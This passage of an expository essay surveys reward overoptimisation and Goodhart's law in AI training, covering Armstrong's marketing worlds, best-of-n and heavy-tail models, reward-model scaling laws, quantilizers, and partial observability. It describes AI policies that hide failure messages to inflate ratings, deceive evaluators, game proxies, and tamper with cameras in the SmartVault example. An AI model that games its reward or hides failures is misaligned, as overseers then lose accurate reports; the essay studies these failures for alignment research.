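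A commenter points out a weakness. Lowering the threshold lets in better worlds than the top scorer, but it also lets in worse ones. With $H$ and $J$ again standing for the rating and the considered judgement, let $t$ be the threshold and $w^{*}$ the world with the highest rating. Choosing at random does better on average only if

$$J(w^{*}) < \mathbb{E}\big[J(w) \mid H(w) \ge t\big]$$

If ratings above the threshold are unrelated to real quality, the top-rated world is on average as good as a random acceptable one. If they still contain some information, it is better. Satisficing therefore helps only when the top-rated world is worse than the average acceptable one, not merely different from the best world. Armstrong agrees that this needs its own argument, and relies on the banana example to argue that in a marketing world, effort put into appearances is taken away from everything else.

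Another commenter is horrified by fixes that amount to doing the wrong thing less effectively. Armstrong later moved partway towards a different remedy, which is to keep optimising but carefully model everything known about one's preferences and uncertainty. He still thought some pressure against optimisation might be useful.

Restricting the number of worlds is another option. Armstrong estimates that the best of a thousand random worlds is very unlikely to be a siren or marketing world, but also very unlikely to be any good, and that finding good ones would probably take at least a trillion. In the comments he illustrates the balance with much larger numbers. Suppose that one world in $10^{100}$ is acceptable and one in $10^{120}$ is a siren or marketing world. The chance that $N$ random worlds include at least one of a kind with frequency $q$ is

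$$1-(1-q)^N \approx 1-e^{-qN}$$

With $N=10^{101}$, the inspector can expect to find ten acceptable worlds, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 22,000. The chance that a siren or marketing world turns up is about $10^{-19}$. With $N=10^{120}$, that chance rises to 63%, and if one does turn up, an inspector who picks the top scorer will pick it.

A commenter called Lumifer suggested taking the first acceptable world, and Armstrong agreed that this was better. On the same figures, if the worlds come in random order, the first one to pass has only about a $10^{-20}$ chance of being a siren or marketing world, however long the search takes. But the figures are only illustrative, and if a tenth of the worlds that pass are deceptive, the rule will choose a deceptive one a tenth of the time. The low risk also depends on the random order. Armstrong concedes that if an evil AI chooses which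 worlds to show, accepting a good-enough one is as dangerous as demanding the best, and probably more so.

### Twenty-five decisions

Armstrong's last remedy is to search only the futures that a few real choices could lead to. Suppose people face 25 yes-or-no decisions that could affect the future of humanity, such as which stocks to buy, which charities to support, or which of 25 very different AIs to turn on together. These give $2^{25}$ combinations, or 33,554,432 worlds. Among so few worlds, a marketing world is unlikely to appear by chance.

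This is about 30,000 times fewer than the trillion random worlds that Armstrong thought necessary, so the method depends on these futures being better than random ones. He expects them to be, because people pick decisions they believe are important. One of his critics adds in the comments that plausible futures are mostly ones that humans help to bring about, and humans act on their actual values, including those that the inspection criteria leave out. These worlds therefore contain some real goodness that the inspector doesn't have to check for.

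Armstrong calls it absolutely crucial that none of the AIs is itself optimising for the inspection criteria. An AI that did so would deliberately make its own future look good, and the small number of worlds would then offer no protection.

The proviso is harder to satisfy than it sounds. A commenter imagines that one of the 25 decisions is whether to buy shares in a small AI company, which several years later builds an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. That AI is more likely to exist if the company gets the money, so it has a reason to make the future that contains it pass inspection, which would take few of its resources. If inspectors look at a predicted image of a random place on Earth, the AI could cover the planet with billboards carrying arguments for building it and instructions for doing so. An inspector persuaded by one might build the AI straight away, whatever they decided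 about the shares.

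## How the gap grows as optimisation gets stronger

Armstrong's marketing worlds score highest because the search considers so many options. A milder version of the problem appears whenever anyone uses an imperfect score to pick the best of several options. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about it in 1975 when discussing monetary policy. It is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department may do more research at first, but later its staff publish many variations of the same paper.

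The slogan leaves open how much worse the measure gets and how quickly, which a small model can help show. Suppose that each candidate answer has a value $J$, which is what the evaluator would think of it on reflection, and that the evaluator gives it a rating $H = J + X$, where $X$ is an error. $J$ and $X$ are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer generates $n$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest rating.

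With 100 candidates, the winner has an expected rating of 3.55 and an expected value of 1.77. With 10,000 candidates, the figures are 5.45 and 2.72. The winner owes half its rating to quality and half to luck, because quality and luck vary equally in this model. In general, a candidate with rating $h$ has an expected value of

$$\mathbb{E}[J \mid H=h] = h\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(J)}{\mathrm{Var}(J)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

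If the errors had only a quarter of the variance of the values, 80% of the winner's rating would be real.

The gap between rating and value grows here from 1.77 to 2.72, so a developer who took the ratings literally would get less value than expected. But the value also grows, and searching more candidates would always increase it further.

### One candidate in a thousand

In a slightly different version of the model, one candidate in 1,000 fools the evaluator, who rates it 10 although its value is −5. The other 999 behave as before.

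| Candidates | Rating without the flaw | Value without the flaw | Rating with the flaw | Value with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.25 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.01 | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 10.0 | −5.0 |

Ratings rise throughout the table. With the flaw, the expected value peaks at about 1.27 with around 40 candidates, where overoptimisation begins, and falls below zero at around 350.

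The chance that at least one candidate is deceptive is 1% for ten candidates, 10% for a hundred, 63% for a thousand and practically 100% for ten thousand. If there is one, a deceptive candidate will almost certainly win, because an ordinary one would need a rating seven standard deviations above average to beat it.

Before any selection, the flaw is hard to notice. It lowers the average value of a candidate by only 0.005 and the correlation between rating and value from 0.71 to 0.65. Someone who carefully inspected 100 random candidates would have a 90% chance of seeing no deceptive ones. Making the flaw rarer only delays the damage, because the outcome depends on the kind of output that gets the very highest ratings. If the flaw affected one candidate in a million, the collapse would come at about a million candidates instead of a thousand.

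### Errors with heavy tails

A single flaw with a fixed rating is artificial. Real errors come in many sizes, and the gap's growth depends on how fast they get rarer as they get larger. In a standard normal distribution, an error above 5 is nearly 5,000 times rarer than an error above 3. If the chance of an error above $x$ is instead $1/x^3$, doubling the size of the error makes it only eight times rarer, so one error in a thousand is above 10 and one in a million is above 100. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as $1/x^3$ does.

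*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves a result about selecting outputs whose rating exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of the selected outputs falls back to that of unselected ones as the threshold rises. The highest ratings then come almost entirely from error. "Catastrophic" here means that the optimisation achieves nothing, which is milder than the model above, where it ends in a value of −5. If the errors instead have very light tails and value has no upper limit, expected value grows without limit.

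The same paper shows how heavy tails can make a penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model ineffective. If errors follow the $1/x^3$ distribution and a model is trained to produce outputs with errors above 1,000 in one case out of a hundred, the average rating rises by at least 10 points and the divergence is about 0.15. If the model instead produces errors above a million in one case out of 100,000, the average still rises by at least 10 points, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. The model can therefore get the same reward with almost no penalty by making its errors larger and rarer. This is impossible with normally distributed errors, because raising the average by 10 standard deviations requires a divergence of at least 50.

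The researchers tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They used two open models from that time to score tens of thousands of texts, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that would score as highly as possible with one of the models, Starling 7B. The best text they found was so improbable that a chatbot using it 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 from its original version, and would raise its average score by less than 0.03 points. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. The tests also didn't measure the errors of human evaluators, only the scores of models that stand in for them.

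Light-tailed errors are not enough either if they depend on an answer's true value. Suppose an evaluator rates very good and very bad answers exactly right but makes normally distributed errors on mediocre ones, too high as often as too low, with a standard deviation of 2. The very highest ratings will still go almost entirely to mediocre answers, because mediocre answers with large errors are more common than answers good enough to earn those ratings. The paper uses an example of this kind to show that light-tailed, unbiased errors guarantee little unless they are independent of true value, an assumption that real reward models probably violate.

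### OpenAI's measurements in 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes with optimisation. Collecting enough human comparisons would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the evaluator and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimised answers against each proxy, by either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

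The gold score typically rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on things like the size of the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much optimisation helps at first, and $\beta$ measures how soon it starts to do harm. For best-of-n, the divergence is about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 3.6 for 100 candidates and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its predictions on 60,000.

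In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. These declines are slow. If a best-of-n score peaked at 100 candidates, the formula implies that selected answers would stay better than unselected ones up to about 5 million candidates. In the model with one flaw in a thousand, the gain was gone before the number of candidates reached ten times its value at the peak. The decline is probably slower in the formulas because trained reward models have many moderate errors instead of one enormous one.

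Larger proxies and those trained on more data were more robust to optimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the model being optimised mattered less than expected, though only two sizes were compared. A policy of 6 billion parameters started better than one of 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold score.

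Gao and colleagues attribute most of the eventual decline to answers becoming unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could. Today's models are far more capable, so extrapolating from the 2022 constants would be unwise.

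Methods such as direct preference optimisation, which skip the reward model, overoptimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when quality is measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models' answers to human-written ones. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic one. Correcting for answer length during training did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

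The main limitation of the 2022 experiments is that the gold model stood in for human judgement. Its scores were correct by definition, so the experiments measured the reward model's errors but not the evaluator's. If the gold model had a weakness like the one the robot hand exploited, an answer that exploited it would have counted as an improvement. Gao and colleagues make this point, using the robot hand as their example.

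Some evidence comes from human raters. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise text with weaker and weaker penalties on divergence, and raters' preference for the summaries rose and then fell. The reward model seems to have favoured triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp". People can see that such a summary is bad, so their ratings reflected the failure, but human ratings can't reveal an overoptimised answer that also fools the rater.

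### How much preference data the search can bear

More comparisons make a better reward model, so they should make stronger optimisation safe. Gao and colleagues saw this happen but did not find a clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the divergence that the developer allows, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

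$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

In their theoretical model, the true rewards of the possible answers are independent normal variables. Any method that stays within divergence $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This matches the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues had seen at small distances. The limit from the data arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. A method that learns only from those comparisons can't, on average, beat the best answer among them, and the largest of $m$ normal variables grows only as $\sqrt{2\log m}$.

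So the allowed divergence should grow in step with $\log M$. For best-of-n, where divergence is close to $\log n$, ten times as many comparisons justify roughly ten times as many candidates. A developer who allows less divergence optimises less than the data could support, and one who allows more risks optimising for the reward model's errors.

Extra data increases the gain only slowly. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested that range with a 70-billion-parameter model as the evaluator and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 test questions and recorded the best gain from each proxy. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for growth proportional to $M$. $\log M$ did nearly as well, at 99.0%,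 so the slow growth is more certain than the square root.

Aouad and colleagues also repeated the experiment with about a third of the labels changed at random, and the pattern persisted, but this is not evidence about errors that all evaluators share. The evaluator was again a model, and they selected and reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy. They list tests with human preferences and actual training as future work.

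### When a growing gap does no harm

An evaluator who gives every answer two points too many creates a constant two-point gap but leaves the ranking unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* uses this case to show that an inaccurate score need not mislead. For best-of-n sampling, any distortion that preserves the ranking is harmless. Training to maximise the average score is more sensitive, because inflating the highest scores can make a risky strategy that occasionally produces a brilliant answer look better than it is.

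Even errors that change the ranking don't always produce the familiar rise and fall in true quality. The same paper describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that select among finished outputs. Depending on the conditions, true quality can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then improve.

A small change to the model above produces something close to the last of these. Suppose one candidate in 100 fools the evaluator and gets a rating of 4 instead of 10, while its value is still −5. The expected value is about 0.5 with ten candidates, but drops to about −1.6 with a hundred, because a deceptive candidate wins half the time. It recovers to about 1.6 with a thousand candidates and reaches 2.7 with ten thousand. By then some good candidates always have ratings above 4, so the deceptive ones lose. Developers who stopped at a hundred candidates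 for safety would be close to the worst point.

Quality can also stay flat while the judged score rises. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a 2026 case in which an automatic process revised the instructions given to a working AI system. One revision raised the rate at which an AI judge accepted the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, mostly by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at finding defects did not change, so the judge's approval was no longer a useful measure of progress.

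### Whether severe divergence is the normal outcome

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that severe divergence is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, which would make the harmless cases exceptions. The argument relies on mathematical work comparing the tail of the error with the tail of the true goal. If the goal has the heavier tail, optimisation stays useful. As the error's tail gets heavier by comparison, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. Human preferences are complicated, and any score leaves out many aspects of them, so the error can grow in many directions. Maier and colleagues therefore conclude that the error is unlikely to have the thinner tail.

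Neth raises a similar worry without assuming anything about tails. In a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the world has several good features that compete for limited resources, and the proxy counts only some of them. Maximising the proxy eventually drives every uncounted feature to its minimum, because the resources spent on it could always go to a counted one. For the same reason, in Armstrong's example, the world with the most bananas has no apples.

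Neth's example has two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. The true value is $x+y$, neither feature can be negative, and resources limit them to $2^x+2^y\le 20$. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximising a proxy that counts only happiness gives 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This is a serious loss for a world that starts with 3 of each, but a small improvement for one that starts with 2 of each. Neth therefore adds the condition that some feature the proxy leaves out already contributes so much that losing it would outweigh any possible gain elsewhere. Under this condition, maximising the proxy is worse than doing nothing. He finds the condition plausible because the world already has at least some balance between the things people value.

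Both arguments show where unlimited optimisation ends better than they show how soon the trouble starts. Neth accepts that his results concern the long run and that optimising a proxy may improve things for a while. Maier and colleagues concede that nobody can measure the tails, since that would require a formula for the true goal. Their claim that the error probably has the heavier tail is therefore a judgement, and the light-tailed scores in *Catastrophic Goodhart* count slightly against it. Their argument that nobody can locate the turning point in advance is more convincing. The measurements that found a turning point all used an evaluator whose verdict counted as the truth, and developers have no such evaluator for the questions they care about most.

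### Stopping early and staying close

Quality often rises before it falls, so developers can stop early. In the model with one flaw in a thousand, stopping at 40 candidates gives an expected value of 1.27, far better than −5. But if the flaw did not exist, stopping early would lose value, because 40 candidates would give 1.53 and ten thousand would give 2.72.

Neth suggests optimising a proxy until things seem to be getting worse, then stopping and building a better proxy. This requires a way to tell, independently of the proxy, whether things are getting worse, and an AI that lets people switch it off. The ratings themselves offer at most a hint. In the model, they rise suspiciously fast once deceptive candidates start to win, from 4.16 to 8.01 as the number of candidates grows from a hundred to a thousand. A developer would notice this only if they knew how fast ratings would rise without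 the flaw, and Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for how proxy scores normally rise.

Developers of chatbots more often use a penalty on KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like early stopping in their experiments. Training settled closer to the starting model. At any given distance from that model, the gold score was the same as without the penalty but the proxy score was higher, so the penalty widened the gap between them. They thought this result might depend on the details of their training set-up.

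Low divergence is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because it limits the average change and not the change in any particular output. In the model with one flaw in a thousand, a policy that produces the deceptive output half the time has a divergence of about 2.8 from the original, compared with 3.6 for picking the best of 100 candidates. The deceptive policy also gets a higher average rating, 5.0 against 4.16.

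Developers can also collect fresh ratings and retrain the reward model during training. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, each with a new reward model, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. They assume that the constants stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up. The improvement comes from catching errors in the reward model before training exploits them much further, and each stage requires a new round of human ratings. Another option is to use several reward models at once, though Neth points out that they may all miss the same thing. Debate between AIs is meant to improve the evaluator's verdict instead of limiting the search.

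### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit that applies to each action separately. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 1$ it imitates the person, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

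If $D(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in the base distribution, the quantilizer picks it with probability

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

With $q = 10\%$, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The one-in-a-thousand flaw therefore appears at most 1% of the time, however high its rating. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that the expected cost of relying on a quantilizer with $q = 10\%$ is at most 10 times that of relying on the base distribution, and at most 100 times with $q = 1\%$.

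In the same model, a quantilizer with $q=10\%$ has an expected value of 1.18. With $q=3\%$ the value is 1.39, which is higher than best-of-n sampling reaches with any number of candidates. With $q=1\%$ it is 1.22, and with $q=0.1\%$ the top fraction contains only deceptive outputs and the value is −5. The developer still has to choose $q$, and the best choice depends on how common the flaw is.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap, because it raises the probability of any output at most $n$-fold. The best of ten and a quantilizer with $q=10\%$ both produce the flawed output about 1% of the time, but the best of ten has an expected value of only 1.03. This fits a result of Taylor's, restated in *when to use quantilization*, that quantilizing gives the highest possible expected score if no action may become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. The same post warns against the alternative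 of maximising the score minus a penalty for unusual actions, because an agent that does this tends to settle on one fixed action. If that action does great hidden harm, the agent causes that harm every time.

The strength of a quantilizer's guarantee depends on its base distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes performance as the visible score plus a hidden part that the score misses. If the hidden part can only be a loss and averages no worse than $-k$ over the base actions, the quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected score minus $k/q$. If hidden losses instead have a known limit but hidden gains don't, either plain optimisation or plain imitation has the better guarantee. If both can be unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee.

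Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor scores. In one, the agent controlled a one-legged hopping robot and was scored on leaning forward, when the real aim was to move forward without falling. Ordinary reinforcement learning gamed the score in all three tasks. Quantilizers did better than ordinary reinforcement learning each time, but they clearly beat simple imitation only with the hopping robot, and only with $q = 1\%$. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

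MIRI lists repeated decisions among the weaknesses of quantilizers. If a quantilizer with $q=10\%$ faces the one-in-a-thousand flaw in 100 separate decisions, the chance that it picks a deceptive option at least once is about 63%. That may be tolerable for a chatbot whose mistakes people can correct afterwards, but not for a system that could do irreversible damage with a single action. Reducing the chance requires a larger $q$, which makes the system behave more like the people it imitates.

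## What the evaluator cannot see

Fidelity can fail even if the reward model predicts every rating correctly and the evaluator reasons well. People rate what they believe happened, and they often see only part of what the system did. Researchers call this partial observability. For example, someone who asks an AI agent to install software usually reads a log or a summary afterwards and doesn't check every change the agent made to the machine. The robot hand was a simple case, because the evaluator had only one camera angle.

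### Ratings follow beliefs

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns in this situation. Let $s$ be everything that happens during a task and $J(s)$ its value in the evaluator's considered judgement. The evaluator sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as the log. From this they form a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, which gives the probability that each possible course of events $s'$ lies behind what they saw. Their rating is the expected value under that belief:

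$$H(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, J(s')$$

The evaluator then compares pairs of observations according to the Bradley–Terry formula. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns $H$ exactly, up to a constant, and training favours the policy with the highest average $H$. Two courses of events that look the same to the evaluator get the same reward, however much they differ in value. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

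Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 1 and a failure 0. An open agent's log always shows the result, so its average rating is 0.5, the true average value of its work. Another agent suppresses every message, so its log is blank whether or not the installation succeeds. The evaluator knows some tools print nothing unless something goes wrong. They think four in five blank logs come from successful installations with such tools, and the rest come from agents that hide everything and succeed half the time. They therefore rate a blank log at its estimated probability of success, $0.8\times1+0.2\times0.5=0.9$. The agent that hides its messages gets this rating every time, well above the open agent's average, although the two are equally good at installing software.

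If the four-in-five figure was accurate when the evaluator formed the belief, 0.9 was the right answer. But training rewards hiding, and eventually nearly all blank logs come from agents that hide. Only half of the installations behind those logs work, so 0.9 becomes too high.

### A more suspicious evaluator

This evaluator already assumes that 20% of blank logs come from hiding agents. If they raise that estimate to 40%, a blank log is worth 0.8, which is still more than the 0.5 an agent gets by being open. If they raise it to 100%, a blank log is also worth 0.5. Accurate suspicion can therefore remove the advantage of hiding here, but it can't make openness the better choice.

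Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this for a case they call unrealistic. If the evaluator knows exactly which policy they are rating, understands how the environment works and updates their beliefs perfectly, the policy's average rating equals its true value.

RLHF strictly favours openness only if the evaluator also penalises hidden failures more than visible ones. In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. A failed CUDA installation loses the agent 5 points, and a failure whose error message it suppresses loses it $5+r$. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent never tried to install it or it hid a failure. When CUDA is worth attempting, RLHF trains the agent to hide failures unless the evaluator, seeing such a log, puts the probability of a hidden failure above $5/(5+r)$. This threshold is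 one half when $r=5$ and 1 when $r=0$, so in the second case even near-certainty isn't enough.

Too much suspicion also does harm. If CUDA would install successfully less than a third of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But an evaluator whose suspicion is above the threshold will think the resulting log probably hides a failed installation. RLHF then teaches the agent to attempt the installation openly, even though it will probably fail, because the evaluator rates a visible failure higher than a log that doesn't mention CUDA.

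### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues name two ways in which a policy can gain from an evaluator's limited view. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates a policy's results, counting zero whenever they don't, and let $E^-$ be the same for underestimates. Writing $\bar H$ and $\bar J$ for a policy's average rating and average true value,

$$\bar H - \bar J = E^+ - E^-$$

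Half the time, the agent that hides its messages fails and gets 0.9 for an outcome worth 0, so $E^+$ is 0.45. The other half of the time, it succeeds and gets 0.9 for an outcome worth 1, so $E^-$ is 0.05. The difference, 0.4, is the gap between its rating of 0.9 and its average true value of 0.5.

The reference policy is the one that is truly best for the evaluator. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher $E^+$ and a higher average rating than the reference. It shows overjustification if it has a lower $E^-$ and a lower true value than the reference, meaning it gives up true value to correct the evaluator's doubts.

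In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of the paper, illustrates deceptive inflation and overjustification with a boy whose parents tell him to clean the house. The boy can sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. He can also take a detour through the living room so that his parents see him with the broom, which is overjustification because the cleaning takes longer and his parents are trying to watch television. Emmons says the definitions deliberately leave out what the agent knows or intends. An agent can learn either behaviour by trial and error without any idea of what the evaluator believes.

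The main theorem is that if RLHF prefers some policy to the truly best one, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because the preferred policy has a higher average rating and a lower true value than the best one, so $\bar H-\bar J$ is larger, which means $E^+$ is higher or $E^-$ is lower.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, that comparisons are unlimited, that the evaluator's choices follow the formula above, and that the evaluator's beliefs stay fixed while the policy changes. Lang and colleagues think real evaluators would do no better than this idealised one. Their paper leaves out the additional danger of an AI that directly tells the evaluator falsehoods about the results of its work. The theorem classifies failures but doesn't measure how common or large they are.

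### When no level of trust works

Sometimes the best behaviour loses no matter what the evaluator believes. In another of the paper's examples, an installer prints errors but stays silent when it succeeds. The agent can skip the installation, run it quietly, or run it with a long log that the evaluator would prefer not to see. Suppose again that half of installations succeed, and that the long log reduces the value of a success by 0.1. Let $q$ be the probability the evaluator assigns to success when the log is blank.

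| Agent's choice | True value | Average rating | If $q=0.8$ | If $q=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | $q$ | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Install quietly | 0.50 | $0.5q$ | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Install with a long log | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Installing quietly is the best choice but never gets the highest rating. Skipping the work leaves the same blank log as a successful quiet installation, without the risk of an error message. An evaluator who trusts blank logs therefore gets an agent that does nothing, while a suspicious one gets an agent that produces long logs. Quiet installation could get the highest rating only if the evaluator rated an error message above a blank log.

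Lang and colleagues also give a case in which no consistent way of rating makes the agent prefer the good action. A good action and a worse one look identical to the evaluator, except that the good one occasionally produces a third, visibly different outcome. If the evaluator rates the shared appearance higher, the agent takes the worse action because it always produces that appearance, and if the evaluator rates the third outcome higher, the agent aims for that instead.

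Filan suggests that overjustification may help people who worry about what their AI is doing and want to design a better one. This seems right for the long log, which carries a penalty of 0.05 but makes the ratings accurate, whereas deceptive inflation has no such benefit.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If developers knew what the evaluator believed, they could apply the rating to the events the evaluator had in mind. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with the robot hand. If an evaluator approves because they think the hand has grasped the ball, developers can infer that grasping is good, but they learn nothing about the value of a hand in front of a ball.

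The 2024 model gives the evaluator a probability for every possible course of events, which no real person has. Lang and Forré instead describe events by a set of features that the evaluator cares about. If $\lambda_i(s)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is really present, $\epsilon_i(o)$ is how strongly the evaluator believes it to be present after seeing $o$, and $w_i$ is what the feature is worth to them, then

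$$J(s)=\sum_i \lambda_i(s)\,w_i \qquad\qquad H(o)=\sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\,w_i$$

Developers who know the beliefs and the ratings can solve for the worths $w_i$, and then use these to score what really happened.

For example, suppose there are two features, working software and a hidden failure. The evaluator gives a score of 1 to an installation that plainly worked and 0.85 to a blank log, which they believe means working software with probability 0.9 and a hidden failure with probability 0.1. If $w$ is the value of a hidden failure, then $0.9\times1+0.1\times w=0.85$, so $w=-0.5$. The developers have learned this even though the evaluator has never knowingly seen a hidden failure. Ordinary RLHF would instead reward each hidden failure with the blank log's score of 0.85.

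To recover the right target, developers must know which features matter, how the AI's actual behaviour maps to those features, and what the evaluator believes after each observation. The evaluator's beliefs must also vary enough. If the evaluator were certain that every blank log meant success, hidden failures would not affect any rating, and the ratings would fit any value of $w$. Lang and Forré call a model complete if weighted sums of the evaluator's beliefs can reproduce every combination of features that can occur, and they prove that the ratings then determine the target.

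Small errors about the evaluator's beliefs can still matter. If the developers in the example thought the evaluator's probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05, they would calculate that a hidden failure was worth −2. With 0.85 and 0.15, they would get 0, and the agent would have no reason to avoid hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues proved that small errors about beliefs cause only small errors in the target when the ratings determine it, but the bound weakens when the beliefs barely distinguish between features, as they do here.

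Lang and Forré accept that nobody has a list of the features a human evaluator uses. They suggest a broader model that "covers" the true one, meaning that it can represent every target and set of ratings that the true model could. Developers might build one from the internal representations of a large language model, if the evaluator's features are weighted sums of the features found there. A covering model that is also complete recovers the right target. I expect it to be difficult to get both at once, because each extra feature adds another unknown worth that has to be determined from the ratings.

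This proposal has not been tested experimentally, but the 2024 paper tested the simpler idea on four toy installation problems with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy in any of them. A version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck because the ratings had not determined the target.

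### The SmartVault

Belief models correct the evaluator's mistakes only if someone can establish what happened. The AI may have that information. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to extract it, using the example of an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond.

An AI controls the building's machinery. Its predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. People judge the predicted footage, and a planner searches for actions whose footage they would approve. Some of these plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor could hardly predict the footage correctly without accounting for the tampering, so its calculations should contain information about it.

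More cameras would help for a while. But Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat them all, and because people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* discusses adding a reporter, a part of the network that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers would train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answered truthfully about complicated ones. But training could produce either a direct translator, which converts the predictor's calculations into human terms, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. If people label every training scene correctly, the two give identical answers in training and differ only when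 footage would mislead a person. For example, if the diamond has gone but convincing fake footage shows it in place, the direct translator answers that it has gone and the human simulator answers that it is there. If people mislabel some training scenes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistakes.

Better-informed labels can expose some reporters that imitate humans, but not all of them. Suppose a person secretly tampers with the camera and then labels the scene. If the camera's software has a hundred flaws and this person exploits the ninth, an observer who checks three others will notice nothing. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong, while a direct translator gets it right. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough human, who checks all hundred flaws, also gets it right, even though it would still be fooled by tampering that no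 human could understand.

Christiano and colleagues consider other remedies, including AI help for the people who write the labels and training penalties meant to favour the direct translator, and describe a way each could fail. They reject a method if they can think of any plausible case in which it goes wrong, so their counterexamples don't show that training usually produces a human simulator. They acknowledge that translating the predictor's understanding may be the most natural way to answer.

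### Eliciting latent knowledge in 2026

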